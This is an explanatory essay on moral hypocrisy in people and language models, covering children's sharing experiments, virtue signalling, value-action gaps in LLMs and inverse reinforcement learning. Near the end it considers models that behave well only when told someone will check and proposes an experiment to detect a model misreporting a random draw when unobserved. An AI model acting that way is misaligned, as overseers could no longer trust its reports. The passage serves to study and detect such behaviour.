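In *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) tried to reproduce the pattern that Valdesolo and DeSteno had reported. Their first experiment repeated the original with 610 Americans in "minimal groups," which researchers create on a trivial basis so that members have no history together. The second used 606 Democrats and Republicans. Neither experiment reproduced the pattern.

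The experiments did find some group bias, but in different forms. Members of the minimal groups favored their own side, while the partisans judged the other side harshly. Robertson and colleagues call the evidence for hypocrisy between groups mixed. These results give reason to doubt that an arbitrary label is enough to produce the full double standard, but they don't show that people judge everyone alike.

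A double standard may also depend on whether a person wants a good reputation. Dong, Kupfer and colleagues, in *Being good to look good*, found that among people who wanted one, those who described themselves as more moral were harsher on others than on themselves. Self-description is therefore a worse guide to people who want a good reputation.

Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, compared people's judgments with their own earlier behavior. They asked 61 participants to choose between a smaller payment and a larger one that meant more electric shocks for a stranger. At least a week later, participants rated how blameworthy it was to take the more harmful option, without knowing that these were the same choices they had faced themselves.

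The researchers multiplied each blame rating by the participant's estimated probability of making the same harmful choice and added up the results. By this measure, 97% of participants were hypocritical to some degree. That is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it seems, because anyone who has some chance of causing harm and assigns some blame for it scores above zero, including a person who would feel guilty and blame herself just as much. The score doesn't show whether people would blame or excuse themselves, because participants rated only harm to others and never their own choices.

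Participants also did a task in which they could rest for a small reward or squeeze a handle for a larger one, with the reward going sometimes to themselves and sometimes to a stranger. Those with higher hypocrisy scores worked about as often as others for themselves but less often for the stranger. When they did choose to help, they squeezed less hard relative to their effort for themselves, and failed more often.

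Contreras-Huerta and colleagues think that some hypocritical blamers have genuine principles but are unwilling to make the effort to follow them, which would be a form of weakness of will. An earlier analysis of the same participants supports this view, since those with higher scores reported more guilt and conflict when they chose whether to harm someone.

The gap between high and low scorers was widest when helping was easy and the stranger stood to gain a lot. That fits poorly with that account, because if effort were overpowering good intentions, we would expect a wider gap when helping was hard. Almost everyone may have given up at the hardest levels, which would hide the difference, or the high scorers may have cared less about the stranger. With 61 participants and no experimental control over their hypocrisy, the study can't determine which explanation is right. It does give some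 reason not to take harsh blame as a sign that the blamer will help.

### The case against moral grandstanding

The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke object to a kind of moral talk that, unlike the cases discussed so far, needn't involve any conflict between words and actions. In *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), they define grandstanding as contributing to public moral discussion largely to make others think well of one's own morality. A grandstander may believe what she says and live by it. "Virtue signaling" is the popular name for much the same thing, although people often use it to imply insincerity as well.

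Tosi and Warmke start from the premise that public moral talk exists to help people improve their moral beliefs and conduct. Grandstanders use it to promote themselves instead. In *Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous* (2021), Neil Levy disputes this premise and argues that showing commitment to norms is itself a central and legitimate function of moral talk. The studies by Jordan and colleagues support Levy's view at least as a description of how moral talk works, because listeners do use condemnation to judge the speaker's character. But the signal is useful to listeners only if the people who send it tend to be committed to the norm, so Levy's defense works better for sincere signalers than for frauds.

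A second premise is that grandstanding pushes groups toward extreme views. If one person calls a policy unfair, the next has to call it monstrous to seem more devoted to justice. Levy replies that it can be reasonable to become more confident after learning how many people hold a view and how strongly. That is true when people reach their views independently. A hundred people who join in because the first five were popular don't provide a hundred pieces of evidence, and a listener often can't tell how many joined for that reason.

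Tosi and Warmke also think that grandstanding makes people cynical about moral talk and wears out their capacity for outrage, so that serious wrongs no longer stand out. This psychological claim depends on how much listeners discount moral displays they suspect are motivated by vanity.

Finally, they consider grandstanding disrespectful, since grandstanders can deceive listeners or use someone's wrongdoing to show off. Evan Westra's *Virtue Signaling and Moral Progress* (2021) instead defends virtue signaling by its consequences. People follow social norms partly because of what they think others approve of. If enough people publicly condemn a cruel practice, even out of vanity, others whom no argument would have persuaded may give it up.

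Tosi and Warmke could accept all this and still say using people as props is wrong. Westra's mechanism also works for bad norms. It can help end a cruel practice, but it can also help a town keep one that most residents privately dislike. Whether virtue signaling does more good than harm therefore depends a lot on what the audience already rewards.

### Less credit for public virtue

Data on how people judge public good deeds make it easier to assess the charge that grandstanding breeds cynicism. In *Virtue Discounting*, Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young ran 14 online experiments with 9,360 participants. Each participant read about a woman who acted generously (for example, by donating blood) or impartially (for example, by dividing food equally), either in public or in private. Participants then rated how generous or impartial she was from 0 to 100.

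| | In private | In public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 84.2 | 71.3 | 12.9 |
| Impartial | 80.1 | 73.0 | 7.1 |
| Both | 82.3 | 72.1 | 10.2 |

The overall difference is moderate (*d* = 0.49). Kraft-Todd and colleagues suggest that impartiality loses less because people see it as an obligation, and doing what everyone expects looks less like showing off. There is also a limit to how impartial anyone can be, but a person who wants to impress others can always give more.

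Participants thought that people who acted in public cared less about doing right and helping others, which explained much of why they rated them lower. In two experiments, some descriptions of generous women didn't mention whether anyone was watching. Participants rated these women about the same as those who acted in private and higher than those who acted in public, so people seem to take credit away for publicity rather than add it for secrecy.

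The size of the discount depends on the wording. In some of the early experiments, participants were told that the public actor knew her reputation would improve, which almost invites them to think less of her. In the two experiments just mentioned, participants were told only whether other people knew what she had done, and the discount for public impartiality was less than half a point. Participants still discounted public generosity with this more neutral wording.

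Bénabou and Tirole's model implies that observers are right to make some adjustment. The experiments can't show whether participants adjusted by the right amount, because the women were fictional and had no true level of generosity.

The results also suggest that cynicism has limits, since even the public actors scored well above the midpoint, meaning participants still regarded them as generous or fair. Tosi and Warmke may be right that repeated exposure to grandstanding would eventually make people more suspicious, but experiments lasting about five minutes can't show that.

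Even if public virtue earns less credit, people display it partly because a deed nobody knows about earns no credit at all. They may also underestimate how skeptical others will be of them. Law, Wylie and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 2,511 participants, reported in *People Are More Skeptical of Others' Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own*. In the second and third studies, people expected others to see their public good deeds as more principled and less motivated by reputation than participants generally judged other people's public good deeds to be.

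The bias did not appear in the first study, which covered only moral goodness, or in the fourth, where each participant made both judgments side by side. It probably matters most when a person is about to post about her volunteering and isn't thinking about how she reacts to such posts from others. If so, many people who signal virtue may not expect to look vain, and an observer shouldn't assume they have calculated the effect carefully.

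### Punishing in front of an audience

Westra's critics might worry most about punishment, where a wish to look good can hurt someone who doesn't deserve it. *Punitive but discerning* (2025) reports eight studies of political disputes, with 15,472 American participants. People expected members of their own party to think well of those who punished offenders against the party's values. They punished more often when fellow partisans could see them, including when it was less clear that the offender deserved it. This happened even among people who doubted that punishment was right.

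The paper found no sign that an audience made people worse at distinguishing clear offenses from ambiguous ones. People expected to gain more approval for punishing a clear offense, and being observed increased punishment at least as much in clear cases as in ambiguous ones. The same was true when the audience was strongly ideological. This counts against the idea that virtue signaling produces indiscriminate outrage, but it supports the milder complaint that it makes people more punitive.

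An audience can still make punishment especially hard to interpret when the offense is ambiguous. Suppose that in private 60% of people would punish a clear offense and 20% an ambiguous one, and that an audience raises these figures to 70% and 28%. The audience adds more punishers in the clear case, but they are a smaller share of the total, 10 of every 70 (14%) compared with 8 of every 28 (29%) in the ambiguous case. Someone who condemns an ambiguous offense in front of her friends is then twice as likely as someone who condemns a clear one to be doing it only because her friends are there.

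## What children and language models learn from people who do not practice what they preach

Young children are still learning how far people's conduct falls short of what they say, often by watching the adults who teach them the rules. Psychologists began recreating this situation in experiments in the 1960s by having an adult teach children one standard while following another.

### Preaching generosity and keeping the money

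Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes (1967), in *Preaching and Practicing*, studied the standards people set for rewarding themselves. An adult taught children either a strict or a lenient standard, then followed either a strict or a lenient one himself. Children kept most closely to the strict standard when the adult had both taught and followed it.

In 1970, James Bryan and Nancy Walbek studied how another person's words and actions affect children's giving. Children won prizes in a game and saw someone either donate some winnings or keep them all. That person also preached generosity to some children and greed to others. The person's example affected how much the children donated, while the preaching made little difference. Children who then advised another child often recommended giving, whether or not they had given themselves. J. Philippe Rushton ran a similar experiment in 1975 and tested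 the children again about two months later. The adult's example still affected how much they gave.

Such effects don't always appear. In an experiment with 54 kindergartners and 54 sixth graders, neither the model's words nor behavior significantly changed how much the children gave to charity.

A child who copies an adult's selfishness may still believe what the adult preached about sharing. A sermon can change her behavior only if it tells her something new or makes her care more about something she already knows. If she already knows that sharing is good, hearing it again adds little. But watching the adult keep the money shows her how seriously people take the rule and what happens when they ignore it.

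### Knowing the rule and keeping the stickers

Children know the rule very early. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave four scented stickers each to children aged 3 to 8 at a Boston museum. Some could put any number in an envelope for another child who would visit later. Others said how many they should share, and in a second study another group predicted how many they would share. The table gives the average answers out of four stickers, and the last column gives the percentage who shared fewer than they said another child should.

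| Age | Should share | Predicted sharing | Actually shared | Fell short of their standard for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 58% |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 | 24% |

Children of every age endorsed sharing about half of their stickers, but only the oldest came close to doing it. The youngest thought the rule applied to them too, since they said that they should share nearly half. But they expected to keep most of the stickers, which suggests that they didn't plan to share equally and then give in to temptation. The researchers also tested self-control by having children say "night" when they saw a picture of the sun and "day" when they saw the moon. Scores on this test did not predict sharing once the researchers took age into account.

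These children weren't hypocrites in Batson's sense either, because they kept the stickers in full view of the experimenter. They knew the rule and agreed that it applied to them, but gave it little weight. A learner who heard a four-year-old recite the rule would be right to think she understood it, but would badly overestimate how much it influenced her. The groups were small, though, and only 11 of the youngest children had the chance to share, so the youngest may have been somewhat more optimistic about themselves than the averages suggest.

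Smith and colleagues think that children share more as they get older because they increasingly apply the standard of fairness to their own choices. Among children who gave a classifiable reason for their choice, 20% of the youngest and 81% of the oldest mentioned fairness or kindness. Statistically, these reasons accounted for the whole link between age and sharing. But the children gave their reasons after choosing, and a child who has just kept four stickers will naturally say that she wanted them. The researchers acknowledge that other models could fit the data.

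The youngest children also overestimated how much others shared. On average, they guessed that another child had left them 2.82 stickers, when children their age actually gave 0.50. Some of this may have been wishful thinking, since they were guessing about a gift to themselves. If it wasn't, they were taking the rule as a description of what people do.

### Flipping a coin to look fair

By the age of 7 or 8, children live up to the sharing rule much more often, but they also care more about what others think of them. In *Children Develop a Veil of Fairness*, Shaw, Montinari and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the two. In their first experiment, a child aged 6 to 8 and an absent child each had two erasers, and the child who was present could either keep a fifth or have it thrown away. Of the 20 children who made this choice openly, 80% had the eraser thrown away.

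An accomplice secretly gave another 20 children a second eraser each, so the experimenter believed they had only one. Accepting another would now look fair while giving the child more than the absent child, and only 25% had the extra eraser thrown away. The accomplice had asked the children not to tell, so they may have accepted partly to keep the secret. In a third group, the absent child got the secret eraser and would also get the extra one. In that group, 60% had the extra one thrown away, which suggests that secrecy alone doesn't explain the result, although the difference from 25% narrowly missed statistical significance.

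The second experiment had no accomplice and put the erasers inside envelopes, so a child could suppose the experimenter had lost count. The share of children who had the extra eraser thrown away fell from 85% to 45%. It was 80% when the eraser would have gone to somebody else, so the children evidently hadn't forgotten how many erasers there were. Appearances mattered to them, but nearly half still turned down an eraser they could probably have kept without looking unfair.

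The third experiment adapted Batson's coin flip for 566 Italian schoolchildren aged 6 to 11. Each child had to assign a colored highlighter pencil to one person and an ordinary pencil to another. The child could choose a prize in front of the experimenter or flip a coin behind a screen and write down the result. The first two rows of the table come from the paper, and the rest are calculated with the formula used for the adult coin flips.

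| | Ages 6–8 | Ages 9–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the coin | 37% | 53% |
| Flippers who reported winning | 61% | 63% |
| Estimated share of losers who misreported | 21% | 26% |
| All children who would flip and accept either result | 29% | 39% |
| All children who would flip and claim a win regardless | 8% | 14% |

Across both age groups, about 24% of the losers misreported, give or take 12 percentage points. That is lower than the roughly 40% in the larger adult studies, though the highlighter may not have tempted the children much. The true figure could also be a little higher, because about a tenth of the children who chose openly took the ordinary pencil, and some flippers may have preferred it too.

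Shaw and colleagues infer that the older children had become more concerned with appearing fair, because they chose the coin more often but were no more honest about the result. The last two rows suggest that this is only part of the explanation. About 10 points of the 16-point rise in coin flipping came from children who would have accepted a loss, so an increase in real fairness could explain most of the rise. That would fit with the older children's behavior in the sticker study. The researchers also acknowledge that some children may have meant to obey the coin and changed their minds behind the screen.

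Francesca Gino, a co-author of this paper, has had several other papers retracted. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators describe who handled the data in their joint papers, four of the five other authors say she did not help collect the data for any of the three experiments, and the fifth gave no information. Alex Shaw wrote in a 2023 message that he ran the eraser experiments in Kristina Olson's laboratory before the two teams merged their projects, and that Gino never had access to those data. She helped design the coin experiment, but Natalia Montinari analyzed the data and oversaw their collection, in which the children's decisions were recorded on paper. Shaw mentions a public copy only of the eraser data. These are the authors' own accounts, but they give no particular reason to distrust the results.

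A child can also endorse a fair procedure and then reject its result without gaining anything. Castelli, Massaro and colleagues (2014), in *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game*, studied children aged 8 to 10 in a game where one player proposes how to divide something and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In the standard version, rejection leaves both players with nothing. The children judged a coin toss to be a fair way to decide the offer, yet they rejected unfair offers that the coin produced. A gap between words and deeds is therefore not always self-serving. These children probably cared about equal outcomes as well as fair procedures and hadn't considered what to do when the two conflicted.

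### When condemnation becomes evidence

In *When Children Treat Condemnation as a Signal*, Hok, Martin and colleagues (2019) told 435 children aged 4 to 9 stories about one character who condemned stealing and another who didn't, and asked who was more likely to steal. From about the age of 7, children expected the condemner to be less likely to steal, and they judged her more harshly if she stole. Younger children did not reliably make this inference.

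In a sense, the younger children were right not to treat a moral statement as a prediction of what the speaker will do, at least if they had learned about people mainly from their classmates. In the sticker study, 70% of 3- and 4-year-olds fell short of the standard they set for others. By the age of 7 or 8, three-quarters of children live up to that standard, so their moral statements predict their behavior better. There is no direct evidence that children learn to make this inference by keeping track of their peers, but it would explain why they begin to make it at about the age when most of them begin to live up to their own standards.

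Older children disapprove of hypocrites much as adults do, but the reason isn't settled. "It may not be inconsistency, per se, that kids are reacting to," Shaw told UChicago News. He thinks children object to people who benefit from their hypocrisy, and he hoped to test how they judge hypocrisy that does not benefit the speaker.

### Beliefs that people pay for

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that learners protect themselves from insincere teachers by looking for what he called credibility-enhancing displays. These are actions that a person would expect to benefit her if she held the belief she professes, but to harm her if she didn't. In his standard example, when someone says a wild mushroom is safe to eat, a learner can be much more confident that she means it if she eats it herself.

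The idea is close to Spence's costly signals, but the person doesn't have to be trying to persuade anyone. The display also tells the learner about the person's beliefs rather than a trait such as productivity. Suppose a learner starts out thinking there is a probability *p* that a speaker believes what she says. If believers perform the action with probability *a* and nonbelievers with probability *b*, then after seeing the action the learner should raise the estimate to

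*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

For example, let *p* be 50%, *a* be 40% and *b* be 10%. Seeing the speaker act raises the estimate from 50% to 80%, but seeing that they have not acted lowers it only to 40%, because most believers don't act either. When many sincere people have good reasons not to act, failing to practice what one preaches is weaker evidence of disbelief than practicing it is of belief.

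In *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (*Nature*, 2018), Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues analyzed a real campaign to promote home solar panels in Connecticut between 2012 and 2015. Each town had a volunteer "solar ambassador" who encouraged residents to install panels through the program, and about a third of the ambassadors did so themselves. According to the near-final draft, which covers 56 towns with 1.4 million residents in total, ambassadors who installed panels through the program recruited 38% more residents than those who did not. After adjusting for the type and timing of the campaign, the researchers estimated the difference at 19 installations per town, with a confidence interval from 4 to 34.

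The ambassadors who installed panels may have been more enthusiastic, or had better contractors in their town. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that some ambassadors' roofs were unsuitable, for instance because they got too little sun. A shaded roof should affect whether an ambassador installs panels but not how hard she campaigns. Using only the differences in installation that roofs could explain, the researchers estimated an effect of 27 installations per town, with an interval from 10 to 45. This method would mislead if ambassadors with shaded roofs tended to live in shady towns, where fewer residents could install panels, but the original result held when the researchers accounted for how many homes in each town were suitable.

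The team also ran online experiments in which participants read an ambassador's appeal and rated how likely they would be to install panels, from 1 to 7. In the first, with 200 people, the average was 5.06 if the ambassador had installed panels and 3.97 if he hadn't. The second, with 399 people, added a detail. Participants learned that someone had accidentally overheard the ambassador speaking in confidence, either praising home solar power or admitting that he saw no benefit in it. His private opinion mattered far more than his roof:

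- An ambassador who hadn't installed panels but privately believed in them got an average rating of 4.89.
- An ambassador who had installed panels but privately doubted them got 2.46.

Once participants knew the ambassador's private opinion, the effect of his own installation shrank from a *d* of 0.75 to 0.25. They were willing to follow an ambassador who didn't practice what he preached as long as they were sure he believed it, so they seem to have discounted the advice mainly because the missing panels made them doubt that he meant it. A third experiment, with 1,206 people, found a smaller effect (*d* = 0.33) for four other uncommon behaviors, such as buying only used goods. The experiments measured intentions, but the field study counted actual installations.

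If children reason in the same way, an adult who praises charity but keeps the money weakens his message by making them doubt that he believes it. The old experiments can't distinguish this from simple imitation. Researchers could repeat them and let some of the children overhear the selfish adult privately regretting that he hadn't given. Hearing this should make children more generous if they are learning what he believes, but not if they are only copying what he does.

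The theory describes how learners identify sincere teachers, who may still be wrong. A person who eats a poisonous mushroom because she believes it is safe gives the most convincing display possible of that belief.

### Learning morality from text

A language model is poorly placed to judge people's sincerity by their actions. A child can watch an adult put money in a collection box, but a model trained on text receives both a sermon on charity and a donation as written words, and writing that one gave away one's savings takes no more effort than writing that others should. Text does contain other evidence about conduct, including court records, confessions and complaints about relatives, but writers choose what to mention, and many private choices are never written down.

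Language models can learn a good deal about moral concepts from text alone. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, using a theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, the researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it processed scenarios about that concern, and subtracted the average activity for other scenarios. The difference gives a direction in the model's internal space, which they could compare with moral labels people had given to Reddit posts.

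The directions separated the concerns much as people do, even in models trained only to predict text. Pushing a model's activity along one of these directions also shifted its answers predictably. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models do more than imitate moral vocabulary. But a concept can influence a model's judgments without much affecting its choices, just as the four-year-olds understood equal sharing but kept the stickers.

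### Stated values and choices in language models

In 2024, Nunes and colleagues used the term "moral hypocrisy" for language models whose judgments of concrete cases did not match the abstract principles they endorsed. This use is much broader than Batson's because it requires a mismatch but no particular motive.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared two ways of measuring values in ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all since overtaken by newer models. The first was a standard questionnaire in which respondents rate how much they resemble people in short descriptions, which gives scores for ten values, such as benevolence, security and power. For the second, the researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write possible actions expressing each value. They arranged the actions into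 15,000 four-option multiple-choice questions and counted how often the ten models chose the options expressing each value.

Across the ten values, the models' questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.32 with their choices. The average was 0.41 for 47 American participants who answered the questionnaire and a sample of the scenarios. Huang's team describes both results as a gap between knowing and acting.

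That description calls for caution because a correlation based on ten values is very imprecise. For a single comparison, the 95% interval around 0.32 would run from about −0.4 to 0.8. The measure also treats mismatches in both directions alike, so a model that chose more benevolent actions than its questionnaire answers implied would count as inconsistent, although people would not normally call that hypocrisy. Neither measure records what a model actually does, since picking an option in a multiple-choice question is still a statement about what one would do.

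The scenarios may also have determined many of the choices. Any two models' choice profiles had a correlation of at least 0.99, and the models' average profile matched the human average equally well. Such close agreement would be surprising if the choices mainly reflected the values of ten separately trained models. A simpler explanation is that some options were better advice. If the option expressing power usually meant bullying a coworker, even people who care about power would rarely choose it.

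When Huang and colleagues reworded the instructions, the models' descriptions of their own values changed more than their advice did. Questionnaire scores typically varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for the choices the models made when giving advice.

The researchers also asked four models to pick the option that best expressed a given value, and the models succeeded 88.7% of the time. Accuracy fell when the models were told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. The largest drop, for Gemini, averaged 3.9 percentage points. Huang's team sees this as resistance to acting on a value that the model can recognize. But a person who cares strongly about achievement doesn't choose the most ambitious option every time, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been realistic portrayals.

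### Principles that outrun the choice

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, studied the reasons language models give by posing six moral dilemmas to 13 models in three styles of prompt. In one dilemma, a man considers saving his dying wife by stealing a drug he can't afford. Other models classified the more than 600 responses by the stages of moral reasoning that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described.

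| Stages | Typical reasons | Models' responses | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Avoiding punishment, self-interest | 1% | About 15% |
| 3–4 | Other people's expectations, rules and law | 13% | About 65% |
| 5–6 | Rights and universal principles | 86% | About 20% |

Prompt style made no significant difference, and even the smallest model mostly gave reasons from the top two stages. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that training on human ratings rewards answers that mention rights and universal principles, so models learn to talk this way whether or not the principles guide their choices.

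That account of the style is plausible, but the study is a weak test of it. The researchers compared general-purpose, coding and reasoning models and found no significant effect of training type. All three groups appear to have been trained in how to respond to users, so the comparison can't show what the models would have written without that training. Models could also have learned the style from books and essays about moral dilemmas, which are full of high-minded principles.

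The researchers also describe "moral decoupling", which is more relevant to hypocrisy. It occurs when a model gives a high-stage justification for a choice that fits a lower stage. The gap was largest in three mid-sized models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models. Overall, though, reasons and choices were strongly associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

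Kohlberg's stages are poorly suited to finding gaps between a model's moral reasoning and its choices because they classify reasons, not actions. The husband in the Heinz dilemma could refuse to steal because he fears prison or because he thinks everyone should respect property, and his reasons for stealing could vary just as much. Calling a choice "low-stage" therefore requires a further judgment about what someone with high principles would do. Some of the apparent gap may arise because the classifier and the model resolve the dilemma differently.

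### A motive, or answers that vary with the question?

To test whether a model is motivated to appear moral, an experiment has to change what the model can gain by appearing moral. Neither of these studies did that. Their results are equally consistent with a model that pretends to have better values than it does and with one whose answers to abstract and practical questions draw on different kinds of text. People write about honesty differently when they discuss principles than when they advise a friend about a job interview, and a model can reproduce both ways of writing without trying to impress anyone.

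Training can also produce something that looks like impression management. If raters prefer answers that mention fairness, training will make such answers more common, even if nothing in the model represents the raters or their opinions. Those answers would still be poor evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. But unlike a hypocrite, such a model would not adjust its conduct according to who might find out.

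The children's experiments suggest how to look for that adjustment. A researcher could have a model divide a desirable assignment and an undesirable one between itself and another agent, with a random draw available. Some runs would indicate that nobody will check the draw, and others that someone will. A further set, modeled on the eraser experiments, would let the model misreport the draw only to benefit a third agent. Errors from misreading the draw or losing track of the instructions should be about equally common in every version, whereas misreporting to look fair while keeping the better assignment should occur mainly when the model itself benefits and has been led to expect no check. Rewording each version several times would show whether the pattern depends on a particular phrase.

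The test works only if the model has something to gain. Batson's students wanted raffle tickets, and the Italian children wanted the highlighter, but it isn't obvious that a model prefers one task to another. The researcher would first need to establish that it does, for instance by letting it choose openly, like the children who took a pencil without flipping a coin. Points that the model was trained to maximize might be a better prize than a pleasant task.

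Even a clear result would leave some doubt about the motive. A model could behave better when its instructions mention a check because it is trying to seem honest, or because text about audits usually goes on to describe careful behavior. Either way, anyone deciding how far to trust the model unsupervised would have to expect the same lapses. The difference would matter more for fixing the problem. A model that responds only to the word "audit" should behave well whenever the word appears, while one trying to avoid getting caught would also look for signs that the audit is real.

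## How to infer values when words and deeds disagree

To find out whether a language model is honest or only avoiding detection, a researcher can vary whether anyone will check, and the same comparison works for people. Suppose a learner hears a student call fairness important, then sees how she divides tasks in public and in private. The learner has to estimate how much she values fairness, how much she values being seen as fair, and how reliably her choices follow her values. Confusing these leads to bad predictions, because a student who cares about fairness but chooses erratically will sometimes cheat in public, while one who cares mainly about appearances will cheat when she is alone.

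### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 95% of people who lose a coin flip accept the result when someone is watching, and 62% do when nobody is. Both figures are invented, although the second is close to what the larger coin-flip studies found. A standard model of choice relates the share who are honest, *p*, to what they care about:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s*(*F* + *xA* − *G*)

The left side is the log-odds of honesty, which is 0 when half the people are honest and rises as more of them are. *F* is the value a person places on being fair, *A* is the value she places on being seen as fair, and *G* is what she gains by cheating. The audience term *x* is 1 if someone is watching and 0 if not. The term *s* is how consistently she picks the option she values more. If *s* is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the one she values more.

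The log-odds are 2.94 with an audience and 0.49 without one. Subtracting the second from the first cancels *F* and *G* and leaves 2.45, which is *sA*, the pull of the audience. But the 0.49 is *s*(*F* − *G*), which depends on both how much a person values fairness and how steadily they choose. Someone who cares a lot about fairness but chooses erratically can produce the same number as someone who cares a little and chooses steadily.

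Changing the stakes separates them. Suppose cheating is worth $1, and the learner raises this to $2 with nobody watching. The table shows two possible results.

| | Half stay honest | One in five stays honest |
|---|---|---|
| Steadiness of choice (*s*) | 0.49 | 1.88 |
| Value of being fair (*F*) | $2.00 | About $1.30 |
| Value of being seen as fair (*A*) | $5.00 | About $1.30 |

The people in the first column care more about fairness and much more about their audience, even though both groups behaved identically at the original stakes. A learner who had tested only one prize could not have known about either difference.

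The calculation treats everyone as alike. If 62% of people were always honest in private and 38% never were, the group's choices at the first prize would look the same, but nobody would be choosing erratically. The learner has to see one person choose several times to learn about her.

The problem is harder if the errors all point in the same direction. Suppose the money feels twice as valuable at the moment of choice as it does on reflection. The first column would then also fit people who value fairness at $4, not $2, but give in to temptation. Doubling the prize again would not help, because the temptation would double too. The learner needs a different kind of observation, such as whether people agree, before the toss, to use a coin they can't rig.

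The student could say that fairness matters whether or not she cared about it, so her remark adds little to the estimate of *F*. But it helps the learner identify which standard to look for. Someone who saw only her conduct might not realize that she considers an equal chance fair, rather than, say, giving the better task to whoever needs it more.

### Why conduct alone is not enough

Computer scientists call the general version of this problem inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behavior that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, and researchers have known since then that many reward functions fit the same behavior.

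Some of this ambiguity remains even if people choose sensibly. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, two sets of rewards can differ by amounts that depend on a person's situation and still produce the same behavior in one environment. Someone who gained a feeling of virtue on entering the coin-flipping room and lost all of it on leaving would act just like someone who never had the feeling. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that if a learner observes behavior in environments that work differently enough, the rewards it infers will carry over to new environments, even if it can't identify them completely.

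Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a worse ambiguity, which arises when the learner doesn't know how rational the person is. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner," meaning whatever turns her values into conduct, including all her biases. The learner sees only the conduct. For any conduct and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so observation alone rules out no values at all. These accounts all fit a student who is honest in public and often cheats in private:

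- She has no values, and her planner produces this conduct whatever she values.
- She is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does in every situation.
- She hates everything she does and always picks the option she values least.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose among many, doesn't help here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. Each of the three accounts takes little more information than a description of her conduct, while a sensible account must also specify how strong each of her biases is. And if the sensible account is that she values fairness and often falls short, reversing both her values and her planner gives an account in which she values unfairness and often fails to achieve it. The reversed account fits her conduct equally well and is about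 as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible accounts are more complex, citing the number and variety of human biases. The results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account is short.

People infer each other's values every day and often agree, which seems to contradict this result. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that they did not get these from observation alone. A learner with no such assumptions can't infer values, no matter how much behavior it sees, but a learner that has them may be able to.

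Asking people what they value doesn't avoid the problem, because speaking is also behavior. A planner (the process that turns values into actions) that makes someone cheat against her values could also make her misdescribe them. To treat her statements as evidence, a learner has to assume that what people say about their values has some tendency to be true. That assumption is reasonable, but more data can't refute someone who rejects it. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against simply adopting people's own judgments of their values, which can change with something as trivial as question order.

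### Modeling a particular weakness

A learner can make progress by assuming that people have specific weaknesses. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models two, false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Its model of temptation divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is the strength of the bias. If *k* is 1 and the delay is in days, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money feels like only $55. She prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but when the 30th day arrives she switches to the $100.

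The researchers applied this to people looking for lunch in a small town. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she would have gone to a closer branch. Her route suggests that she preferred the café and did not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but knows the donuts would tempt her, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model works backward from such routes to estimate preferences, beliefs and biases together.

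In one test, a person ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's longer route. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts. The model that did gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 27 of 50 human judges (54%) agreed. Evans and colleagues count this as a match, but guessing might also produce that split.

Their other experiments are better evidence that people reason this way. When 120 participants already had evidence that someone preferred the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation for a visit to the donut shop. Without that evidence, other participants more often suggested that the person liked that particular shop or didn't know about the closer one. The same caution makes sense for the student who cheats at a coin flip. Weakness of will becomes a plausible explanation when there is independent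 evidence that she values fairness. The best evidence would be something like Beth's detour, such as asking someone else to flip the coin.

The model can detect only the weaknesses that its designers built in. It has no term for wanting to look good, so it would infer the wrong values for a hypocrite who ate at the café only when her vegetarian friends were in town. Human judgments are also an imperfect test of the model, since people could make the same mistake.

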